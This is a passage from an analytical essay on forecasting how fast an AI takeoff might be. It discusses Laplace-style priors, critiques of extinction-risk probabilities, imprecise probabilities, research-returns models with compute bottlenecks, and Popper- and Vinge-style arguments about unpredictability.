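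Davidson's solution was to start with a much lower chance of success on the first trial, which also weakens the effect of later failures. In one of Davidson's examples, you arrive in an unfamiliar country and it doesn't rain for ten days. If you began by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance, you should now give it 1 in 12. If you began at 1 in 50, you should only go down to 1 in 60, because ten dry days are roughly what you expected.

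To choose the starting figure, Davidson used several reference classes:

- Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so Davidson allowed for that by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century. This gives about 1 in 300 for the first year.
- If two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the figure should be below 1 in 130.
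- Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. Davidson expected less than half of one to arrive in the next decade, which puts each below 1 in 100.
- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1 in 170 a year, though Davidson doubted that this was much like building AGI.

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. His preferred figure was 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

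However, effort may be better measured by researchers' working years or by computing than by calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing they used were growing quickly, so the next 15 years would contain a large share of all the effort up to 2036. With similar starting assumptions, counting researchers' working years raised the estimate to 8%, and counting computing raised it to 15%. Davidson weighted the three measures equally, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Less favourable assumptions gave 1%, and more favourable ones gave 18%.

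Most of the drop from Laplace's figure to Davidson's therefore comes from comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. Someone who rules out all comparisons cannot justify that correction and is left with Laplace's rule, which would have put the probability of AGI by 1957 at 50%.

Davidson also considered the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But people made very little technological progress in most of those years. If each year counts in proportion to its progress, and the starting figure is 1 in 300, the estimate rises back to about 3%.

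The trials in Davidson's report are only a convenient way to describe how much total effort AGI might take, and the method doesn't need them to be real. This answers an objection from a reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, who thought the whole exercise useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" that could have a probability. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two.

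These calculations are now out of date because they deliberately leave out what AI systems can do, which has since become the best evidence about when AGI will arrive. Davidson listed this omission as a weakness at the time. The calculations still support the general point that a few decades of failure are weak evidence that something is very hard. In 2021, a forecaster could therefore justify a chance much below 5% only by having expected, before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

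These figures are also about arrival, not speed, and the method doesn't carry over to speed because nobody has seen a takeoff, so there is no run of failures to count. If someone applied Laplace's rule on the day T began, the estimated chance that takeoff would be over within a year would be 50% with yearly trials, 92% with monthly trials and 99.7% with daily trials. The answer depends so heavily on the length of a trial because there is no record. After 65 years of failure, switching from yearly to monthly trials only changes the 18.5% to 18.7%.

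### Whether the numbers are only guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They object to governments using these estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

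Their reason is that no records or model can support the probabilities, which is also why they reject cost-benefit calculations for AI. They grant that such support is a matter of degree, since even a car insurer's estimate might change by about 20% with a different set of past accidents.

Asteroids are an exception, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, by contrast, the unknowns are about technology and government.

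That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters' judgements about AI differed by a factor of a hundred or more within a single tournament in 2022. A forecaster with a good record on other questions might cite it as a reason to be trusted, much as Knight's manufacturer relies on his past decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a record is almost no evidence of whether someone exaggerates rare risks.

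One thought experiment compares two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so when the true chance is one in a million, her forecast is 10,000 times too high. This hardly affects her score. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, so each time she says 1% and the event doesn't happen, it adds only 0.0001 to her penalty.

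If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead on Brier score, or about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, another common measure. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε = 1% of events, and their scores on those events differ very little. The average gap in Brier scores is roughly ε³, while the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed is about 1/ε⁶. For the logarithmic score, it is about 1/ε⁴.

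The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasters who give a very low probability to an event that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't decide between 1% and one in a million therefore has a reason to report the higher figure.

The calculation works for an overall score on a mixture of questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration. A tester could detect it by asking only about rare events. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were the right probability for each event, the chance of that would be about 5%. With 1,000 events, it would be about 1 in 23,000. It is harder to tell whether someone who judges rare floods and bank failures well would also judge AI well, because that again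 requires deciding which cases are similar to AI.

Estimates that nobody can check may also be useful in conversation. People understand "very unlikely" in different ways, and calling a risk negligible is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Numbers can also show what would change someone's mind. Suppose Ann gives a 50% chance that T is under a year, and an 80% chance that an AI will find a much better way to train AI by next summer. Ben gives 2% and 10%. If an AI does find one, Ann can raise her 50% to 62.5% at most, because she mostly expected it, while Ben could raise his 2% to as much as 20%. They now know which event to watch for, even if neither can defend their original number.

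Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked whether uncertainty about the risk also counts against their own claims. "Likely" is a probability judgement, and if nobody has the records or the theory to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

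This is a good objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say they examine high estimates more strictly because people are using them to argue for limits on freedom. That is a reason to ask more of those who propose the limits, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. Similarly, someone who dismisses a T of six months as a guess can't then promise that we will have decades to prepare.

Another reader pointed out that these probabilities depend on what people do about them. If governments were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but governments would still need to prepare. For asteroids, we can avoid this problem by estimating the risk if nobody did anything. We can't do this for AI, because AI doesn't exist unless people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. Estimates of T have the same problem,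 because a government that expected a takeoff in six months might slow it down. A forecaster should therefore say what they assume governments will do.

### Giving a range of probabilities

A forecaster who finds a single number too precise can give a range instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. On the usual view, the person definitely believes one thing is more likely than another only if every member agrees. The idea goes back partly to Keynes, who, according to the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix*, argued in 1921 that nobody can put a number on every probability.

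The three forecasters in the table above put the chance that T is under a year at 1% to 99.7%. They all agree that T is less likely to be under a week than under a year, but they disagree on whether it is probably under a year.

People often seem to think in ranges. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the opposite. The choices make sense if red has a chance of exactly one third, blue has a chance of anything from zero to two thirds, and people prefer to know the odds. (Some economists think people are just suspicious that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.)

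Giving a range of probabilities also distinguishes being undecided from thinking that two options are equally good. If you think two bets are equally good, adding a penny to one should make you choose it, but if you can't compare them, you may still be undecided. A forecaster who gives exactly 50% for a T of under a year is claiming that even-odds bets for and against it are equally good, when it is usually more honest to say that they can't compare the two.

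But a wide range can leave a decision open. The precaution in the earlier example was worth taking whenever the chance of the loss was above 2%, so a committee whose estimates ran from 9% to 91% would agree to it. If the estimates ran from 1% to 99.7%, the committee would be split and would need another rule, such as acting on the highest estimate.

A more serious problem is that evidence may never narrow the range. Vallinder calls this *belief inertia* in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose a forecaster has no evidence about T and therefore admits every opinion that the lack of evidence allows. Some of these opinions put the odds against a fast takeoff at a thousand to one, others at a million to one, and so on without limit. Others put equally high odds on a fast takeoff. The forecaster then learns something that is 100 times more likely if takeoff will be fast than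 if it won't. The probability of a fast takeoff rises under every opinion, but under some it started so low that it is still almost zero. The range therefore still runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

Vallinder argues that this affects almost every belief of someone who starts in this way. To learn anything, they have to leave out the members of the range that respond least to evidence, but they have no evidence yet to show which ones those are. Their choice is therefore arbitrary, and avoiding arbitrary choices was the main reason for using a range. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of ranges does not have this problem.

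The range of probabilities for T being under a year can narrow if it starts out narrower than complete ignorance would make it. If the committee's odds run only from 1:100 to 100:1, the range begins at about 1% to 99%. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if T is under a year than if it is longer changes this to between 50% and 99.99%. But a forecaster needs some reason to stop at 1:100 rather than extend the range to 1:1,000,000, such as knowing how long it takes to run an experiment or build a chip factory.

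## Predicting speed from causes instead of comparisons

Someone who refuses to compare takeoff with any earlier event might still get around the symmetry reply by calculating T from a *causal model*, a description of the processes that produce an outcome. These processes include running experiments and building chip factories, and a forecaster who knows how long they take knows something about what makes T long or short.

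In 1942, Enrico Fermi predicted an unprecedented event, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, from its physical causes. His team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and in a bigger pile more of these neutrons hit an atom before they escape. Fermi calculated that the reaction would be able to sustain itself once the pile had 57 layers of bricks. His team added the 57th with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing, whereas anyone who had only extended the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

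In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tells this story but warns that nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood uranium. He hoped to answer the rougher question of whether an AI's self-improvement would accelerate or peter out.

### One process behind many growth curves

The historical evidence on whether self-improvement would soon peter out seems contradictory. A chess program with more computing power can look further ahead, but each fixed gain in playing strength requires multiplying the computing power again, which suggests that self-improvement would soon slow. But better software can play better with less power. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and did 11.8 billion calculations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop chip that did 2.4 billion. Evolution didn't slow down much either, since it did not need ten times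 as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Science may be slowing, though. The number of papers published doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

Yudkowsky rejects both choosing whichever of these cases suits one's view of T and calling it all unknowable. The processes did not get their curves at random, and these facts are all true together, so they must describe different parts of one relationship between effort, computing power, software and results. In chess, for example, playing strength depends on the computer's speed and on how long programmers have worked on the software. A model that includes both can explain the slow gains from faster computers and the quick gains from better programs. Most of these processes also behaved regularly for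 a long time, so people who call everything unknowable may be predicting less accurately than they could.

This is a good answer to someone who has given up on forecasting, but most of the work remains, because many models could fit the same few facts and still give different values for T.

### Why a reliable trend can break

Causal models are most useful when the causes of a trend are about to change. Economists learned this from the Phillips curve, a trade-off in their data in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. The data came from a time when the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped, hoping to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and changed their plans. The trade-off no longer held, and in the 1970s the country had high inflation and high unemployment together.

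In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may depend on that policy, so it may not predict what a different policy would do. This argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*. A forecaster should therefore model whatever would stay the same under both policies, such as what people want and what technology allows.

Yudkowsky applies causal reasoning to Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why a chart showed computers improving at the same rate before and after a $1,000 machine had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered off the cuff that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers produce the trend.

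Suppose engineers double chip speed every 18 months, and from now on the engineers are AI systems running on the chips they improve. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5 months, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the chips would be infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky believes only that chips should improve faster once the engineers run on them, not that this figure is right. A critic might reply that chips could get harder to improve as quickly as the engineers speed up. Yudkowsky answers that if the difficulty had been rising that steeply all along, human engineers couldn't have kept up exponential progress. It would be an odd coincidence if the difficulty jumped just as AI took over.

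One could also object that we can measure the speed of chips but not this "difficulty". In response, Yudkowsky returns to his example of minds a million times faster than ours, which physics seems to allow. In about 21 hours, such minds could do as much thinking as a person who lived from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip. This is convincing about the time spent thinking, but building the factory and testing the chips also take time.

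### A model of AI doing its own research

Recent models usually focus on software rather than chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use better AI software for research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of construction.

The most important number in these models is the *returns to research*, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing.

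Suppose r is 1.2. To double efficiency, the total amount of research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling takes 78% more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If the same number of people did the research, each doubling would also take 78% longer than the last. But if AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling then takes 1.78/2, or 89%, of the time the last one took.

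For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the results are:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

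When r is above 1, the gains from extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down. The calculation assumes that:

- AI does all the research.
- Doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done in a month.
- Research never has to wait for computing power, data or slow experiments.
- r stays the same throughout.

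No real process can reach infinity after 9.2 years. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so r must eventually fall below 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. The model could still be accurate for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

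The speed of a takeoff depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on r, so a takeoff with r below 1 can complete ten doublings sooner than one with r above 1. If r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take about nine years. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes two years, ten doublings take almost 13 years.

T also depends on how many doublings separate an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers from one far more capable than any person, and nobody knows that number. Efficiency is also not the same as intelligence, and Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of labour, while AI could also use its research to become smarter. AI would probably do so if that helped more, so he thinks the model may give a lower limit on what could happen.

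### Estimates of r and of speed

The best-known recent estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. They compared growth in the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with estimates of how quickly software had improved. They did this for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

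Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the range they thought 90% likely to contain the true value was about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two ranges, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included values both above and below 1.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Many language models use a technique called residual connections, which draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of papers about language omits that research. The essay also calls the software data weak because they give only an average rate of improvement over several years.

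Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became roughly three times as efficient each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96, which is just below the threshold, whereas their first method gave a value above it.

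Chan and colleagues used published estimates to calculate how much AI progress could speed up after full automation. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Each later doubling took 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, and companies would need only about five weeks to make the gains that currently take them a year.

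The first doubling might be even shorter, because the calculation starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. They divided the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the 500,000 that an AI produces in a researcher's working day. They allow for the estimate being off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million would far exceed the thousands of people who do this work now.

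The paper's calculation uses averaged estimates in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If doubling the number made progress exactly twice as fast and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The original figures also imply infinite progress after about 19 months, only two months after the speed-up reaches tenfold, and the model may have stopped being realistic by then.

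A tenfold speed-up measures how quickly software improves, not how capable the AI has become, so it is not an estimate of T. Scenarios and more detailed models try to connect the two. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence within months.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later replaced the calculations behind that scenario. It forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automation was complete. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. These changes concern when automation will arrive, not T.

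More detail doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters. Changing the one that determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster who builds a causal model to avoid reference class tennis, or arguing over which comparison to use, may therefore end up arguing over a parameter instead.

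The limits of software are even harder to estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relied on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one author agreed that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very large explosions.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in which AI improves chip technology as well as software. These loops could continue after software reached its limits, but T would then depend partly on how quickly manufacturers could produce the new chips.

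### Computing power as a bottleneck

The assumption most likely to make the estimate of T too short is that AI researchers never have to wait for computing power. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and a company that doubles its number of AI researchers doesn't automatically get more chips for their experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimated that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. In a competitive market, this suggests that computing also contributes about two-thirds of the research output. Doubling the number of researchers while the computing for experiments stays fixed would then produce only 26% more research. If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency still needs 78% more work, so it takes 41% longer than the last one, rather than 11% less time. With this correction, all the essay's estimates imply that progress slows down.

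This makes a large difference to T. Suppose that ten doublings are enough to reach AI far more capable than any person, and that the first takes 4.5 months. With an r of 1.2, the ten doublings take about 28 months if computing is no obstacle and about 28 years if it contributes two-thirds of the research. The two estimates differ only in what the forecaster assumes about experiments. The 28-year estimate is probably too long, because companies would go on buying chips.

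Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. This may not solve the problem, because it also lets companies train larger models, and experiments may have to grow with them. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, whose limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow this way, but might if researchers can learn what they need from small ones. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this, but some ideas that look good in a small model might fail in a large one.

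AI research also needs data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research may suit this method because a system can quickly test whether a change helped, while biology often needs slower real-world experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it is better than people at everything, which would make T longer for anyone who requires both.

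Some tasks may also be hard to automate. That would delay the start of T more than it would lengthen T, because T starts only when AI can do all the work of AI researchers.

### How long each round takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, there can be only so many rounds in a year, so progress can't become infinite by any particular date. It can still accelerate very quickly if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last.

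Fermi's pile shows how much the speed of a chain reaction depends on the length of each generation. For every 10,000 neutrons in one generation, there were 10,006 in the next. The count doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If prompt neutrons, which atoms release immediately, had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

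In AI, the longest delay is probably the main training run, which can take three months or more. If each round needed a new three-month run and doubled efficiency once, progress could not exceed four doublings a year, only one and a half times the present rate, however many AI researchers there were. A tenfold speed-up would then require shorter runs or bigger gains from each one.

Chan and colleagues note that companies can also avoid some of the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training, and by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. They found no direct evidence of how much delay this could avoid. For T to be a few months, it would have to avoid much of the delay, or a few rounds of training would have to bring very large improvements.

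### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve itself fast enough, and for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

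Thorstad also cites Moore's law. Chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but by the end of that period it took 18 times as much research to maintain the same rate of progress. He considers this unsustainable, and many forecasters think the trend has ended or soon will.

These figures are good evidence that research gets harder, which the model already takes into account. An explosion depends on whether research gets harder faster than the number of AI researchers grows. An 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings. A chip that improves by a factor of two every two years doubles about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. That is roughly five doublings of chip performance for each doubling of research, well above the threshold of one. Some of the extra spending went on equipment, which AI can't copy as it copies itself, so r would be lower if only the number of researchers increased.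 Even so, the history of Moore's law is poor evidence that ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that rapid growth often doesn't last, which is a bigger problem for the model. In 1960, a well-known model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026. It is now about eight billion. The projection had some basis. Over a very long period, population had grown faster as it got larger, plausibly because more people could have more ideas about how to feed everyone. But then people in much of the world began to have fewer children. A forecaster who calculates T from a constant r could make the same mistake by leaving out a cause that hasn't mattered yet.

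Ord's point about the limited range of a model applies here too. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, so a model could be badly wrong about how growth ends but useful for several decades before then. T depends on whether AI becomes far more capable than any person before growth flattens out.

Thorstad thinks claims of sustained growth of this kind are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. In a model from Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A low prior for that curve seems right, but T could be short even without acceleration. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would grow a thousandfold in under four years.

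A thousandfold gain in efficiency may not make an AI a thousand times as intelligent, and it may be unclear what that would even mean. Thorstad mentions a claim that the intelligence of artificial systems grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make such claims both true and relevant to an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about quantity, suggesting that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have little effect on the world.

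The model could also underestimate how fast progress would be. Yudkowsky argues that better minds are worth more than extra ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. If each gain in efficiency also makes AI researchers more insightful, counting the researchers will underestimate how much research they do.

### Whether a causal model avoids analogy

A causal model doesn't require anyone to have seen a takeoff, but it still needs numerical estimates. The estimates of r come from data on research done by humans, so a forecaster who uses them for T has to assume that extra AI researchers will affect progress in much the same way as extra human researchers did.

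Predicting the speed of an unprecedented technology by comparing it with earlier ones is like a couple planning their kitchen and estimating the plumbing time from how long human plumbers take, when a robot will do the work. They need a reason to think the robot will take about as long as a person.

The Lucas critique, which Yudkowsky used against Moore's law, therefore also applies to r. Companies were rapidly adding both researchers and computing power while software improved, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may have depended on the extra computing. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves results a lot when computing is plentiful but relatively little when it is scarce. If AI greatly increased the amount of research while the supply of chips grew slowly, r might be lower than it has been. Filling other gaps in the estimates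 could raise r. Most, for example, leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

The model's equation also comes from studies of economic growth, where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a takeoff, the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. It is reasonable here to demand, as Hanson does, that people test an abstraction on familiar cases before trusting it on strange ones. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

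Fermi had less reason to worry about this. He could expect neutrons to behave in the 57th layer as they had in the earlier ones, with good reason, and his team could check the count after each small movement of the rod. Some facts about T also don't depend on who does the research. A chip takes as long to do a calculation for an AI researcher as for a human one, and a given training run needs the same number of calculations whoever designed it. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how long a particular experiment would take, but should be much less confident about how many experiments AI researchers would need or how much they would learn from each.

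The symmetry reply is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can estimate T without a similar past case. But a person who accepts a causal model also has to accept past experience as evidence about at least some of its parts. They can't use a trend in software efficiency to argue for a short T and then dismiss the evidence that research gets harder on the grounds that AI is unprecedented, since r depends on both.

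Some of the missing numbers can be measured before T begins. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly giving researchers different computing budgets to see how much progress each group makes, and testing whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. The most informative tests might cost as much as training one of the largest models, so few organisations could run them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. As AI takes over more of the work, such reports would help forecasters estimate r from research done by AI.

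## Predicting the direction of change when the path is unknown

A forecaster who can't settle on a value for r, and so can't say how long a takeoff will last, may still be able to say where it will lead. The couple renovating their kitchen don't know whether the plumber or the electrician will come first, or whether the work will take three months or nine. But they can be fairly sure the finished kitchen will have running water, because they asked for it and the builder knows how to provide it. It is less obvious what could justify the same confidence about a new technology, and several writers have argued that nothing could.

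### Why nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). *Historicism* was his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its next stages. As Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper thought his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons":

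1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper justified the second step by arguing that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because then they would already know it. This is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can predict other things about future knowledge. An engineer who expected in 1975 that chips would keep getting denser was right, even without knowing which inventions would make this possible. Popper also allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under given conditions. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

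Takeoff would consist largely of new knowledge, so his argument applies to it about as strongly as it could to anything. Nobody can list the discoveries AI researchers will make during T, but people can still estimate how quickly they will come.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and illustrated it with a Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, he describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that he has invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it later.

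MacIntyre's argument shows that a prediction can't describe an invention completely before anyone has invented it. Before the wheel existed, someone could still have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Many machines are also easier to describe than to build. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines four centuries before the Wright brothers flew, and people can describe an AI that does all the work of AI researchers without knowing how to build one. MacIntyre's argument is stronger for results that nobody has a concept for yet, and a takeoff might produce many of those.

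As a young man, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves.

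Yudkowsky (2007) attributes a much stronger conclusion to Vinge, that the future after the creation of smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable". This doesn't follow from the point about chess moves, and Vinge didn't consistently believe it. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that "our old models must be discarded" at that point, but he also made several forecasts. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based on the trend in computer hardware. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, comparing it to the way humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He also thought governments couldn't prevent it, because every advance in automation gives whoever has it a competitive advantage.

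Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for the months after the Singularity, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. His essay is therefore poor support for assuming by default that no analogy applies.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either of them, the best one he could find. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

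He gives a more ordinary example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't say whether the friend will turn left or right at any given junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

Someone can be surer of a result than of any step towards it. Arbital explains this by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can't tell which is best, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. You then have the same expectations for each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you have probably missed something, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

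In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom however unpredictably it bounces, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the cases differ, because someone who knows the chances at every bounce can work out from them where the ball will end up, while with Kasparov you also have to know that he is trying to win.

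A third commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat responds to any change in the weather. People know this from the thermostat's design, but hardly anyone knows how Kasparov chooses his moves, and the commenter said we expect him to win because of his track record.

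The chess argument relies on a base rate, so it depends on past experience after all. Predictions about modern chess programs do too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,700, compared with a human record of 2,882. By the standard formula, a gap that large means Stockfish should take about 99% of the points, but ratings are calculated from the results of earlier games. The essay also argues that Stockfish wins even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human.

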